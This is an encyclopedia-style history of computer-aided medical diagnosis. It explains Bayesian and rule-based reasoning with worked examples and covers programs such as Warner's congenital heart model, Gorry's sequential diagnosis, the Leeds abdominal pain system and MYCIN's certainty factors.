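# Computer-aided differential diagnosis from the 1970s to now: categorical and probabilistic reasoning in medicine

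## Differential diagnosis and two ways of reasoning about it

Computer-aided differential diagnosis is the use of a program to work out which diseases could explain a patient's condition, usually as a ranked list. Researchers have built such programs since about 1960. The first were probability calculators and computerised flow charts. Later ones stored specialists' knowledge, and the newest use language models, neural networks that learn from large amounts of text and answer in ordinary language. Doctors use "differential diagnosis" to mean both the list of candidate diseases and the process of narrowing it down. In the MIT lecture *Differential Diagnosis* (2019), Peter Szolovits describes a doctor listing what might be wrong with the patient and then trying to figure out which it actually is.

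### From complaint to diagnosis

A consultation starts with a complaint, such as a cough or chest pain. The doctor asks how it began, examines the patient and perhaps orders tests. The results are called findings, which are any facts about the patient that bear on the diagnosis. They include symptoms, such as dizziness, which only the patient can feel, and signs, such as a rash, which another person can observe. A few findings are enough to suggest hypotheses, which guide what the doctor asks or tests next. The National Academies' *Improving Diagnosis in Health Care* (2015) describes a cycle of gathering information, interpreting it and forming a working diagnosis, which may be one disease or several. The doctor repeats the cycle until the information seems sufficient.

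Most diagnostic reasoning in general practice is intuitive, according to *Information theory and diagnostic reasoning in primary care*, and experienced doctors often recognise a disease before they have consciously analysed its features. For example, they can recognise Lyme disease at a glance from a bull's-eye rash. They reason more slowly when the patient's findings fit several diseases, or none. They then take each candidate disease in turn, work out what else the patient should have if it were the right one, and check for it.

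It is hard to know when to stop collecting information. *The challenge of cognitive science for medical diagnosis* lists what doctors call "premature closure", settling on a diagnosis before collecting enough information to exclude the alternatives, as a common cause of error. The article also points out that deciding what information to collect is part of the reasoning. A program that starts from a finished list of findings skips that part, because a doctor has already done it.

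### Categorical reasoning

Categorical reasoning means deciding by a definite rule, without weighing degrees of belief. In 1978, Szolovits and the physician Stephen Pauker argued that medicine needs both categorical and probabilistic reasoning, and they gave two examples of categorical rules. One is to give sodium to a patient whose blood sodium is very low. The other is to culture the urine of a patient who complains of pain on urination and to consider a urinary tract infection. The sodium rule goes directly from a finding to a treatment, without mentioning a disease.

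Rules of this kind can be joined into a flow chart. The Child Health Task Force's *Pneumonia Flowchart* (2019) is for health workers who see small children with a cough or trouble breathing. The worker asks whether the child can drink or breastfeed, vomits everything or has had convulsions, and looks for danger signs such as unconsciousness or a chest that draws in with each breath. If there are none, the worker counts breaths. The cut-off for fast breathing is 50 breaths a minute for a child of 3 to 11 months and 40 from 12 to 59 months. The count can determine whether a child is given an antibiotic, since WHO (2014) recommended oral amoxicillin for children with fast breathing and no danger sign or chest indrawing.

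A child who takes 45 breaths a minute falls below the cutoff for fast breathing at eleven months and above it at twelve, though the illness is the same. The rule is crude, but the health worker needs no laboratory or arithmetic to apply it, and a supervisor can see afterwards exactly which step led to the antibiotic.

Categorical rules work poorly for patients who do not fit them. In the 1970s the MIT health centre used colour-coded paper sheets to assess common complaints. In 1973, staff seeing a woman with a suspected urinary infection would have ticked boxes until they reached either a red box containing a conclusion or a suggestion for another test. Szolovits, whose headache a nurse once assessed this way, calls the approach very fragile. The sheets take no account of unusual cases, experts need a great deal of effort to agree on them, and they go out of date. MIT stopped using them soon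 after 1980. Junior doctors still keep similar manuals for tropical diseases, because a doctor who trains in Boston sees too few cases to learn from experience.

### Probabilistic reasoning

Probabilistic reasoning combines numerical weights of evidence for and against each hypothesis. It begins with a prior probability, the chance that the patient has the disease before the doctor considers a given finding, and ends with a posterior probability, the chance afterwards. The finding's sensitivity and specificity determine how much the probability changes. Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease who have the finding or test positive. Specificity is the share of people without the disease who lack the finding or test negative.

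Bayes' rule, named after the English minister Thomas Bayes, does the conversion. For a disease D and a finding S,

P(D | S) = P(D) × P(S | D) / P(S)

Here P(D) is the prior and P(S | D) is the probability of the finding in people with the disease. If the finding is a positive test, P(S | D) is the test's sensitivity. P(S) is the probability of the finding in everybody, and P(D | S) is the posterior.

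Suppose that 1% of the people who take a test have the disease, and that the test has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%. Counting people is the easiest way to work out what a result means, and it is how Morgan, Meyer and Korenstein (2022), in a brief for the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ), would like medical schools to teach the subject. Out of 10,000 people, 100 have the disease, and 90 of them test positive. Of the 9,900 who don't have it, 5%, or 495, also test positive. Only 90 of the 585 positive results are correct, so a person with a positive test has about a 15% chance of having the disease. That is up from 1% before the test, but the person is still probably healthy. After a negative result, the chance is about one in a thousand.

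The same calculation is quicker in odds. The prior odds are 1 to 99. A positive result is 18 times as common in people with the disease as in people without it (90% against 5%), a figure called the likelihood ratio. Multiplying gives odds of 18 to 99, or about 15% as before. A second finding multiplies the odds again, with the old posterior odds as the new prior odds. Another positive result from an equally good test would raise the probability to about 77%. This holds only if the two findings are conditionally independent, meaning that once we know whether the patient has the disease, knowing one finding doesn't help predict the other. If a harmless substance in the patient's blood triggers both tests, the second positive result adds almost no evidence.

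Bent and colleagues (2002), in *Does this woman have an acute uncomplicated urinary tract infection?*, reviewed nine studies and put the chance of infection at about 50% for a woman who comes in with any one of the usual symptoms. Painful urination alone has a likelihood ratio of only 1.5. But in the one study that looked at combinations, painful and frequent urination without vaginal discharge or irritation had a ratio of 24.6. That raises a 50% chance of infection to about 96%, so the history alone can practically make the diagnosis. No questions, examination or dipstick test could reliably lower the chance enough to rule infection out.

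A categorical rule can be a limiting case of a probabilistic one, in which the probabilities are 0 or 1. If every patient with a disease has a certain finding, its absence rules out the disease, and if nobody without the disease has it, its presence proves the disease. Few findings are that reliable. Koplik's spots, small spots inside the cheek, are traditionally considered proof of measles, but the National Academies cites reports of them in other viral infections.

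Doctors seldom calculate the probability of disease, and their estimates are poor. Morgan, Pineles and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy of Practitioner Estimates of Probability of Diagnosis Before and After Testing*, surveyed 553 doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in American primary care. They asked how likely a person who tests positive is to have a disease that affects 1 person in 1,000, if the test has 100% sensitivity and 95% specificity. The median answer was 95%. The correct answer is about 2%, because about 50 healthy people test positive for every person with the disease.

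The survey's everyday cases show more clearly where the error arises. One concerned a man with foul-smelling urine but no pain or difficulty in passing it. Respondents gave a positive urine culture about the right weight, with an implied likelihood ratio of 9, the same as in the literature. But they started from a 20% chance of infection when the evidence supported 1% at most, so they finished at 80% when the true figure was below 9%. More than half of the respondents were still in residency, but fully qualified physicians also overestimated. *Family physicians overestimate diagnosis probabilities regardless of the test results* found the same tendency among 414 doctors in Istanbul, in all six of its scenarios.

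### How sure a doctor needs to be

To act on a posterior of 15%, a doctor also needs to know what is at stake. Decision theory's rule is to choose the action with the highest expected utility, which is the value of each possible outcome multiplied by its probability and added up. *Uncertainty and Decisions in Medical Informatics* (Szolovits, 1995) works through a simplified case of a patient with a gangrenous foot, on a scale from 0 for death to 1,000 for full health. The patient rates life without the foot at 850. Amputating the foot now carries a 99% chance of survival, so its expected utility is 841.5. Drugs offer a 70% chance of full recovery, a 5% chance of death and a 25% chance that the gangrene spreads, in which case the best remaining option is to amputate the leg, with an expected utility of 686. The expected utility of drugs is therefore 871.5, slightly higher than that of immediate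 amputation. If the patient had rated life without the foot at 900, immediate amputation would have been the better choice on the same medical facts.

For a single disease and treatment, this reasoning gives a treatment threshold, the probability of disease above which treating does more good than harm. If B is the benefit of treatment to a patient who has the disease and H its harm to one who does not, the threshold is H / (B + H). A treatment whose benefit is nine times its harm is worth giving at any probability over 10%. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* explains that this is why a doctor may treat for malaria when it is not very likely, but wants to be almost certain of lung cancer before starting chemotherapy.

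Testing complicates this a little, because tests cost money and can mislead. In *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), Pauker and Jerome Kassirer derived two thresholds for the probability of disease. Below the lower one the doctor should neither test nor treat, above the upper one the doctor should treat without testing, and a test is worth doing only in between. In a National Academies example, an abnormal exercise test would put the probability of disease at 98% and a normal one at 76%, so a doctor who would treat at either figure has little reason to order the test. A diagnosis therefore needs to be only as precise as the next decision requires. Doctors may never need to distinguish two diseases that have the same treatment, and a 5% chance of a quickly fatal disease may deserve attention before the most likely diagnosis.

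### What a program needs

A categorical program needs rules written by people. They can draw on specialists' knowledge and textbooks, so they can begin without patient records, and they must keep revising the rules as medicine changes. The main difficulty is handling patients whose cases they did not foresee.

A probabilistic program needs a prior probability for every disease and the probability of every finding in each disease. With ten diseases and twenty yes-or-no findings, that is 210 figures if the findings are conditionally independent. Without that assumption, the program needs a probability for each combination of findings, and there are more than a million combinations for each disease. Even the 210 figures are hard to get. The AHRQ brief describes figures for the accuracy of questions and physical examination as largely unavailable, and local rates of disease as difficult to obtain.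 The simplest version of the method also assumes that the patient has exactly one disease and that it is on the program's list. Szolovits warns that if the disease is not on the list, the answers can be nonsense, because the program must still divide 100% among the diseases that are.

Throughout the history of these programs, people have asked whether they reach the right diagnosis and whether they can justify it to a doctor who doubts it. Accuracy depends heavily on the patients, so a figure from rare and puzzling cases may be a poor guide to how well a program would do in an ordinary clinic. A doctor can check a flow chart's answer by retracing the steps, and can break a posterior probability down into a prior and a likelihood ratio for each finding. But if doctors start from priors that are several times too high, a program that calculates correctly will often seem wrong to them.

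The last question is whether doctors use the program, and doing well on the other two has not guaranteed that they will. In the mid-1970s most researchers expected doctors to consult programs on difficult cases, as they would an expert colleague. By 1995, Szolovits wrote, researchers expected only that programs would run in the background of the medical record and catch mistakes.

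## Bayesian programs and flow charts, 1959 to 1975

Many early diagnostic programs followed a plan that Robert Ledley, who had trained in dentistry and physics, and Lee Lusted, a radiologist, published in *Science* in July 1959. *Reasoning foundations of medical diagnosis* (Ledley and Lusted, 1959) based diagnosis on logic, probability and value theory, used one after another.

In Ledley and Lusted's method, logic first rules out diseases the patient cannot have, such as one that always causes a fever when the patient has none. Bayes' rule then gives each remaining disease a probability, and value theory picks the treatment with the highest expected utility. When the doctor cannot assign probabilities to the outcomes, the method uses maximin, a rule from game theory that picks the action whose worst outcome is least bad.

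They also assumed that the probability of a finding in a given disease was stable enough to publish in a textbook. If so, one team could collect those figures once for everybody, and this assumption shaped the programs of the next fifteen years. They expected priors, however, to vary with the place, the season and the kind of patient a doctor sees, so each doctor would have to estimate them locally and keep them up to date.

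In *Reasoning Foundations of Medical Diagnosis Revisited*, Fieschi and Gouvernet looked back at the plan after forty years and thought its main weakness was that it took in all the findings at once, so it could not help the doctor decide what to ask next. They attributed this partly to the computers of the time, which processed jobs in batches and could not interact with a user.

### Warner's program for congenital heart disease

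Homer Warner and his colleagues in Salt Lake City were among the first to turn the plan into a working program. They chose congenital heart disease because heart catheterisation or surgery could later show whether a diagnosis was right. In 1961 Warner, Toronto and colleagues published *A Mathematical Approach to Medical Diagnosis*, which included a table of 33 rows and 50 columns. The rows were 32 heart conditions and "normal", and the columns were findings, including the patient's age, blueness of the skin, murmurs and features of the electrocardiogram. Each cell held the probability of that finding in that condition. The figures came from published studies and from 1,035 patients referred to the laboratory. For rare defects, the team estimated the probabilities from the defect's effects on the circulation.

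The doctor ticked the patient's findings on a sheet, and someone punched them onto a card. The computer multiplied each condition's prior probability by the probability of each finding given that condition, divided the result by the sum of the results for all 33 conditions, and printed every condition with a probability above 1%.

Absent findings also count as evidence. Warner and colleagues illustrated this with two imaginary diseases with priors of 23% and 77%. The patient has the first and third of three symptoms but lacks the second. The first disease produces the three symptoms in 10%, 70% and 60% of patients, and the second in 80%, 20% and 50%. For the first disease the program multiplies 0.23 × 0.1 × 0.3 × 0.6, where 0.3 is the chance that a patient with that disease lacks the second symptom. For the second disease it multiplies 0.77 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.5. The second disease therefore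 has a probability of about 98%.

In one real case, the findings that were present gave a probability of about 61% for tetralogy of Fallot, a combination of defects that includes a hole between the heart's lower chambers. When the program also considered the absent findings, that fell to 11%, and the probability of a narrowed outlet to the lungs, with no hole, rose to 83%. Surgery confirmed the narrowing. Without the patient's complaint of breathlessness when lying down, the probability of this narrowing would have been 97%. Warner and colleagues came to suspect that five such items, including tiredness, chest pain and fainting, misled the program as often as they helped it, because doctors could not judge them reliably and the statistics were poor.

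In the first 36 cases, the program's most probable diagnosis was right at least as often as that of three experienced cardiologists. *Evaluation of a Computer Program for Diagnosis of Congenital Heart Disease* (Toronto, Veasy and Warner, 1963) reported a larger test, in which three doctors made 202 assessments of 74 patients. Each doctor listed possible diagnoses with a probability for each, and the program did the same from that doctor's findings. The table shows how often the doctors and the program gave the correct diagnosis a probability of at least 1%, and the average probability they gave it.

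| Who examined the patient | Doctor listed it | Program listed it | Doctor's average probability | Program's average probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paediatric cardiologist | 95% | 89% | 76% | 73% |
| Clinical physiologist | 96% | 93% | 63% | 67% |
| Third-year resident | 76% | 88% | 48% | 50% |
| All three | 88% | 90% | 61% | 62% |

The program's two-point lead over the doctors in listing the correct diagnosis is due entirely to the resident's lower score. Both of the more experienced doctors did slightly better than the program, and their initials show that they were Veasy and Toronto, two of its authors. The program could still help a beginner, since it listed the right diagnosis much more often than the resident did from the same observations. But it could not make up for poor observation. It gave the correct diagnosis an average probability of 73% when the cardiologist had examined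 the patient and 50% when the resident had.

The priors were also less reliable than they appeared. In the table, normal hearts were 10% of referrals, but they made up 32% of the assessments in the new series. Atrial septal defect, a hole between the upper chambers, was expected in 8% and found in 18%. The series was small, but it came from the same laboratory as the original figures. In *Experience with Baye's Theorem for Computer Analysis of Congenital Heart Disease*, Warner, Toronto and Veasy (1964) judged the program as accurate as an experienced specialist.

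### Choosing the next test

Warner's program needed every finding before it started. Anthony Gorry, then at MIT, wanted one that would ask for findings as it went, as a doctor does. *Problem-Solving Strategies in a System for Computer-Aided Diagnosis* (Gorry, 1967) described a program for sequential diagnosis, which chooses tests one at a time based on earlier results. The program needs the priors, the probabilities of findings, a cost for each test and a loss for each possible misdiagnosis. After each result, it updates the disease probabilities. It then compares the expected loss of making a diagnosis immediately with that of doing each available test first, and chooses the option with the smallest expected loss.

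Suppose a patient has a 30% chance of a serious disease. Leaving the disease untreated causes a loss of 1,000 units, and treating somebody who doesn't have it causes a loss of 100. If the doctor has to decide now, treating has an expected loss of 70 and not treating has one of 300, so the doctor should treat. Now add a test that has a sensitivity and specificity of 90% and causes a loss of 10. The doctor would treat only after a positive result, so the expected loss is 30 for missed cases, 7 for needless treatment and 10 for the test, or 47 in all. This is less than 70, so the test is worth doing.

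If the first test is positive, the probability rises to 79%. A second test of the same quality would not change the decision, because even a negative result would only bring the probability back to 30%, where treating is still the better choice, so the program stops and gives its diagnosis. If the first test is negative, the probability is about 4.5%, and a second test is worth doing because it cuts the expected loss from 45 to about 24.

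Finding the best strategy would require looking ahead through every possible series of tests and results. This quickly becomes impossible, since there are more than 1.8 million ways to order five tests chosen from twenty. Gorry therefore let the user limit how many tests ahead the program looked, and had it ignore tests relevant only to improbable diseases. The resulting strategy might not be the best, but a computer of 1967 could calculate it.

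Gorry tried the program on Warner's heart data and on bone tumours, using figures from the radiologist Gwilym Lodwick. The tumour version covered nine tumour types and 32 tests. For each of twelve real patients, it began with about nine easily observed facts, such as age and the tumour's location, and asked for the rest as needed. Gorry concluded that asking for tests in sequence could substantially reduce their number. In this trial he assigned a cost of one unit to every test and 100,000 to every wrong diagnosis. He admitted that these values were arbitrary, and no hospital had a list of values for each mistake.

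Gorry and Barnett's *Sequential Diagnosis by Computer* (1968) presented the method to doctors in the *Journal of the American Medical Association*. The method deals with the gap that Fieschi and Gouvernet noticed in Ledley and Lusted's plan, but it needs more numbers than Warner's program, and some of them are value judgements that no patient record contains.

### Abdominal pain in Leeds

Tim de Dombal and colleagues in Leeds, England, developed the Bayesian program that doctors used most. It dealt with sudden abdominal pain, for which the usual question is whether to operate. The program chose among seven explanations, including appendicitis, a perforated ulcer, an inflamed gall bladder and "non-specific" pain, which generally gets better by itself. Like Warner's, it assumed that findings were conditionally independent, and it took its probabilities from the records of earlier patients.

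In 1972 de Dombal and colleagues reported in the *British Medical Journal* on 304 patients, studied as they were admitted. The program was right in 91.8% of cases, compared with 79.6% for the most senior doctor to see each patient. The patients were ordinary emergency admissions, so the comparison is a better guide to practice than one based on selected cases.

A program's accuracy could depend on where its probabilities came from. *Computer-Aided Medical Diagnosis* (Rogers, Ryack and Moeller, 1979), a review for the US Navy of 58 tested programs, cites an experiment by Leaper, one of de Dombal's co-authors. The program was right in 91.1% of cases when it used probabilities from patient records and in 82.2% when it used doctors' estimates. A second team found a similar gap, but a third found that estimates worked as well as records and cost less to collect.

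The choice of formula mattered much less. About 60% of the 58 programs used Bayes' rule, but other statistical methods were usually within a few percentage points of its accuracy on the same patients. The accuracy of the Bayesian programs ranged from 57% on a group of lung diseases to 100% on two bowel diseases. Rogers and colleagues thought the number and type of diseases probably explained most of the variation, so a program's accuracy means little without the list of diseases it had to tell apart.

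A much larger study of the abdominal pain program, published in 1986, covered eight centres, more than 250 doctors and 16,737 patients. Doctors' first diagnoses were right in 45.6% of cases before the computers arrived and 65.3% afterwards. Among patients with appendicitis, the share whose appendix had burst fell from 23.7% to 11.5%, and unnecessary operations fell by almost half. Doctors used the system in three-quarters of the cases where they could have. The study compared the periods before and after the computers arrived, and no hospitals were randomly assigned to go without them, so its results cannot separate the effect of the calculation from that of the standard form on which doctors had to record their findings. Having to ask every question on a form may improve a junior doctor's diagnoses even without a computer.

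Contrary to what Ledley and Lusted's assumption would suggest, hospitals that used the program with the Leeds probabilities did not match the accuracy seen in Leeds, even after they adjusted the priors to their own patients. One likely reason is that the probability of a finding in a disease can differ between hospitals. Doctors press on an abdomen differently and disagree about what counts as tenderness, and patients may reach one hospital a day earlier in their illness than they reach another. In practice, a hospital needed to collect its own figures, which takes years for uncommon diseases.

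### Flow charts for nurses

During the same period, other teams avoided probabilities altogether. In Boston, Beth Israel Hospital and MIT's Lincoln Laboratory wrote flow charts that let nurses and physicians' assistants deal with common complaints such as urinary symptoms. These charts, like the coloured sheets at the MIT health centre, were what Rogers and colleagues call "logical" rather than statistical methods.

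These charts worked mainly because they were for triage, which means sorting patients by how urgently they need care and who should provide it. A nurse using one only had to recognise patients with a simple problem and a standard treatment, and send everybody else to a doctor. The nurse did not need to find out which of thirty diseases a patient had. An unusual patient, whom a diagnostic chart would have failed to diagnose correctly, was referred. The designers could also make a chart as cautious as they liked, though more caution meant more referrals.

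This depends on having a doctor nearby. Rogers and colleagues were writing for the navy's hospital corpsmen. A corpsman could be the only medically trained person aboard a submarine, and had little experience of serious disease because the crews were young and healthy. A corpsman at sea could not easily refer a difficult patient, and would gain more from a program that could work through the difficult cases too.

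### How many numbers a program needs

A small example shows why conditional independence is attractive. A program has to distinguish ten diseases using five tests, each positive or negative. In the most general case, the probability of a result may depend on the earlier results and their order. There are 10 possible first results, 80 sequences of two results, 480 of three, 1,920 of four and 3,840 of five, or 6,330 in all. The program needs a probability for each sequence in each disease, which comes to 63,300 figures.

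If the order of the tests does not matter, each of the five tests is positive, negative or not done. That gives 3⁵ = 243 combinations, or 242 excluding the one with no tests done, so ten diseases require 2,420 figures. If the test results are conditionally independent given the disease, the program needs only the probability of each of two results on five tests in ten diseases, which is 100 figures. Half of these can be calculated from the other half, because the probabilities of a positive and a negative result add up to 100%.

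Warner's table, with fifty findings and 33 conditions, needed 1,650 figures even with independence.

### What the assumptions cost

Szolovits reports that the standard method assumed a patient had one disease from a fixed list and that findings were conditionally independent given that disease. He adds that it was nicknamed "Idiot Bayes" for its simplicity.

A Bayesian program that treats overlapping findings as independent counts the same evidence twice. For example, doctors grade the loudness of heart murmurs from 1 to 6, and a murmur of grade 4 or higher can be felt on the chest as a vibration, called a thrill. "Louder than grade 3" and "with a thrill" are therefore nearly the same observation. Suppose two diseases are equally likely, and such a murmur occurs in 80% of patients with the first and 20% of patients with the second. Hearing it makes the odds of the first disease 4 to 1, or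 80%. A program that treats loudness and thrill as independent multiplies the odds by four twice and gets 16 to 1, or 94%. If the murmur is absent, the probability of the first disease should be 20%, but the program calculates 6%.

Warner and colleagues warned against counting related findings as separate evidence. They did not list clubbing, a swelling of the fingertips, as a separate finding because it occurs in the same patients as severe blueness of the skin. They also grouped descriptions of the same murmur so that the program would count only one of them. Even so, their list had overlapping entries, some for murmurs with a thrill and another for any murmur louder than grade 3.

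Counting evidence twice often has little effect on the order of the list. In the example, the first disease ranks first at both 80% and 94%, which may be why Bayesian programs did about as well as their competitors when researchers scored them on the top diagnosis. But the error matters in a program like Gorry's, which uses the probability to decide when to stop testing. If it calculates 94% instead of 80%, it may give its diagnosis when one more test would have been worth doing. Gorry let users declare that certain findings were related in a certain disease, but somebody had to know about each relationship and enter it. Networks that represent such links directly came later.

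A program with a fixed list of diseases cannot diagnose a condition missing from that list. The Leeds list of seven, for example, had no entry for pregnancy outside the womb, which can cause severe abdominal pain. Adding an entry for "other" is difficult because, as Szolovits points out, nobody can say how common "other" is or which findings it should produce.

Assuming that a patient has only one disease is less of a problem in emergencies, because two unrelated acute illnesses rarely occur at once. The assumption is often false for chronic disease. If an elderly patient has both diabetes and heart failure, the program still makes the probabilities of all the diseases add up to 100%, so evidence for one lowers the probability of the other. Warner's table partly avoided this problem by listing some combinations as separate entries, such as atrial septal defect with and without a narrowed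 outlet to the lungs. This works when few defects occur together, but listing every pair of ten diseases would add 45 entries, each needing its own column of figures.

Gorry's program sorted the findings into groups, each explainable by at least one disease. A severe cough and a sore ankle, for example, became two separate problems. The program started with the group that had the highest expected seriousness, so it might put aside several signs of a cold to follow up one that suggested cancer. Grouping the findings helps when the problems have little in common, but it helps less when two diseases produce the same finding, because the program stops looking for other causes once one disease explains it.

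### Gorry turns to the experts

Gorry wrote in *Computer-Assisted Clinical Decision-Making Project* (1972) that he had decided early in the 1970s to put more effort into helping doctors make decisions. He and kidney specialists built a program that chose both tests and treatments for acute kidney failure. In that work, Gorry and his colleagues criticised other programs for treating every misdiagnosis as equally harmful, which he had also done in his own bone tumour trial.

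The specialists knew many things that a table of probabilities left out, such as how a failing kidney produces each abnormal result, which findings belong together, and when a result is so odd that the laboratory should repeat it. By 1973 Gorry was arguing that a program would need medical concepts of this kind to advise doctors, and would also have to converse with its users and explain its advice. His group began to study how experienced doctors question patients, in order to write that knowledge into a program.

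## MYCIN, its rules and its explanations, 1972 to 1981

While Gorry's group at MIT was studying how experienced doctors question patients, a group at Stanford began writing down specialists' knowledge as rules. Their program, MYCIN, grew out of discussions between doctors and computer scientists in the spring of 1972. It became the best-known early expert system, the term for a program that reasons from knowledge collected from specialists and stored explicitly. Edward Shortliffe, a medical student, wrote it for his doctorate, working with the computer scientist Bruce Buchanan and the physicians Stanley Cohen and Stanton Axline.

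MYCIN advised on serious infections, at first blood infections and later meningitis, which affects the membranes around the brain. A laboratory often needs a day or more to identify the organism, and some patients would die if treatment waited, so doctors have to choose antibiotics on incomplete evidence. They need to cover the likely and the most dangerous organisms without giving drugs that would harm the particular patient. MYCIN's differential diagnosis was a list of organisms, and a consultation ended with a recommended prescription.

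### The rules

MYCIN had 200 rules in 1975 and almost 500 by 1978. Each rule had a conclusion that applied if all its conditions held. Most rules also had a certainty factor, a number from -1 to 1 for how strongly the evidence supports or opposes the conclusion. In the most often quoted rule, if an organism is gram-positive (it holds the violet dye in a standard laboratory stain), is round and grows in chains, there is suggestive evidence, with a factor of 0.7, that it is a streptococcus.

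Other rules chose drugs. One in Shortliffe's *Details of the Consultation System* (1976) excludes five antibiotics, including erythromycin and vancomycin, when the patient has meningitis. Its certainty factor is 1, so it works as a categorical rule. Another lists the drugs to consider against a type of gut bacterium, with values of 0.99 for clindamycin and 0.28 for tetracycline.

The Stanford group kept MYCIN's rules separate instead of joining them into a flow chart, so that a specialist could add or correct one rule without reworking the rest. For each patient, the program worked out which rules to use and in what order.

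### A consultation

MYCIN chose which rules to apply by backward chaining, working back from a possible conclusion to the facts that would support it. Its main goal was to decide whether the patient had an organism that needed treatment and, if so, to choose the drugs.

Suppose a laboratory has grown bacteria from a patient's blood but has not yet identified them. After some routine questions, the program tries to determine the organism's identity. It asks the doctor first, in case the laboratory already knows. The doctor answers that it is unknown, so the program retrieves every rule that could establish it, including the streptococcus rule.

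The program checks that rule's conditions in order. It asks for the stain result and then the shape, and the doctor enters gram-positive and coccus (a round bacterium). It then asks how the organism grows. The doctor thinks the bacteria form chains but isn't sure, and enters "chains" with a certainty of 0.8. The program gives the three conditions together the certainty of the weakest, 0.8, and multiplies it by the rule's 0.7. The evidence for streptococcus is now 0.56.

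If the stain had been gram-negative, the rule would have failed at its first condition, and the program would not have needed the growth pattern. A condition also failed if its certainty was 0.2 or less, which stopped the program from asking a series of questions to follow up very weak evidence.

Some conditions had to be inferred because the doctor could not report them directly. One example is whether an organism in a blood sample is significant, since it may be a contaminant from the patient's skin. The program then looked for rules that could establish the condition, and for further rules that could establish the conditions of those rules, until it reached questions the doctor could answer. Because several organisms might be plausible at once, it tried all the relevant rules unless one settled the matter with certainty.

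Backward chaining kept the questions relevant, but unlike Gorry's sequential program, MYCIN did not weigh the value of an answer against the burden of getting it. It asked a question because a rule required the answer, even if the answer was unlikely to change the treatment.

### Why not ordinary probability?

Shortliffe and Buchanan had intended to use probabilities. Cohen and Axline described their inferences with phrases such as "suggests" and "lends credence to", and a scale from 0 to 1 seemed a natural way to record the strength of each inference. Bayes' rule was the standard way to combine evidence in diagnostic programs.

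MYCIN's developers gave up formal probability partly because they lacked the data. No hospital had records from which to calculate the probability of every finding with every organism, and the usual shortcut was to assume that findings were independent of one another given the organism. David Heckerman's encyclopaedia article *The Certainty Factor Model* says that many artificial intelligence researchers worried about these practical limits at the time.

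The specialists' answers also conflicted with probability theory. Someone who accepts a 0.7 probability that an organism is a streptococcus must accept a 0.3 probability that it is not. The specialists accepted 0.7 for the rule but rejected 0.3, because they did not consider round, gram-positive bacteria in chains to be evidence against streptococcus at all.

Shortliffe and Buchanan therefore kept evidence for a conclusion apart from evidence against it. They published their model in 1975, with two measures defined in terms of probability. The measure of belief, MB, is the share of the remaining doubt about a hypothesis h that a finding e removes:

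MB = (P(h | e) − P(h)) / (1 − P(h))

If a finding raises the probability of a disease from 20% to 80%, it removes 60 of the 80 points of doubt, so MB is 0.75. The measure of disbelief, MD, works the same way for a finding that lowers the probability:

MD = (P(h) − P(h | e)) / P(h)

The certainty factor was originally MB minus MD. In practice nobody calculated it from probabilities. The specialist simply supplied a number.

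When two rules support the same conclusion with factors x and y, the program combines them as

x + y(1 − x)

When two rules support the same conclusion with certainty factors of 0.4 and 0.6, MYCIN combines them as 0.4 + 0.6 × (1 − 0.4) = 0.76. The first rule removes 40% of the doubt, and the second removes 60% of what is left. The order of the rules makes no difference, and no number of uncertain rules can take the total past 1.

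MYCIN originally calculated a certainty factor by subtracting the strength of the evidence against a conclusion from the strength of the evidence for it, so one opposing rule could outweigh many supporting ones. The retrospective *Uncertainty and Evidential Support* describes eight or nine rules that support an organism and together bring the measure of belief to 0.999. A single opposing rule with a strength of 0.8 then cuts the certainty factor to 0.199, just below the 0.2 threshold, and the program drops the organism. Bill van Melle, a member of the project, changed the formula in about 1977. The new version divides the difference by 1 minus the smaller of the two strengths, so the same evidence gives about 0.99.

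### Independence again

In *Probabilistic Reasoning and Certainty Factors* (1976), Barclay Adams of Massachusetts General Hospital showed that much of the model could be derived from probability theory rather than being an alternative to it. The rule for combining two measures of belief follows from Bayes' rule if the findings are independent both among patients who do not have the disease and in the whole population. Shortliffe and Buchanan had not stated these assumptions.

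Independence in the whole population is a much stronger condition than the conditional independence that Warner and de Dombal assumed, and it limits the numbers a specialist can consistently give. Suppose a disease has a prior probability of 1 in 11, and a finding with a measure of belief of 0.7 raises it to 8 in 11. A second finding, independent of the first both among patients with the disease and in the whole population, can then multiply the probability by at most 11/8, because the probability cannot exceed 100%. The second finding's measure of belief alone therefore cannot be more than 0.04. A specialist asked only about that finding could not know this and might well say 0.5.

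Adams also found that certainty factors could rank hypotheses in the wrong order. In his example, the evidence raises the probability of one disease from 80% to 90% and of another from 20% to 80%. The first disease remains more probable, but its certainty factor is 0.5 and the second's is 0.75, because the factor measures how much the evidence changed the probability. Eric Horvitz and Heckerman pointed out in *Modular Belief Updates and Confusion about Measures of Certainty* that other artificial intelligence researchers had also confused the strength of a belief with a change in belief.

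The distinction also weakens the argument based on the specialists' refusal to accept 0.3. If 0.7 describes a change in belief, probability theory does not require the same findings to count 0.3 against streptococcus. A finding that triples the odds of streptococcus cuts the odds against it to a third.

Heckerman's *Probabilistic Interpretations for MYCIN's Certainty Factors* (1985) extended the analysis, showing that the original definition did not agree with the formulas the program used. Suppose an organism has a prior probability of 1%, and two rules support it with factors of 0.4 and 0.6. By the definition, the two findings separately raise its probability to about 41% and 60%. If they are conditionally independent, Bayes' rule gives about 99% for both together. MYCIN's formula gives a combined factor of 0.76, or about 76% by the same definition.

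Heckerman kept the formulas and changed the definition of the certainty factor. One suitable definition converts a likelihood ratio L above 1 into a certainty factor of 1 − 1/L. A factor of 0.4 corresponds to a likelihood ratio of 1.67 and a factor of 0.6 to one of 2.5. The product of the two ratios is 4.17, which converts back to a factor of 0.76. Under this definition, MYCIN was multiplying likelihood ratios, as the early Bayesian programs did, and needed the same assumption of conditional independence.

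MYCIN therefore also counted overlapping findings twice. Separate rules of 0.75 for a loud heart murmur and its thrill would combine to 0.94. The Stanford group knew of a related problem. If any one of three findings justifies a conclusion with a certainty factor of 0.5, a specialist might write a separate rule for each. A patient with all three findings then gets a combined factor of 0.875, even if the specialist thinks the second and third add nothing.

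MYCIN also had no prior probabilities. The group argued that with many possible organisms each prior is small, and that for a small prior the original certainty factor is close to the posterior probability. This was reasonable for the identity of an organism but not for yes-or-no questions, where one of the two answers must have a prior of at least 50%.

### Did the numbers matter?

Shortliffe had noticed many of these limitations himself. In January 1976 he wrote an internal memo with five alternative models and argued that one of them, which used prior probabilities, deserved careful consideration. The group never implemented it because they were short of time, the program was already making good decisions, and some members preferred to ask a specialist for one number per rule instead of two or more.

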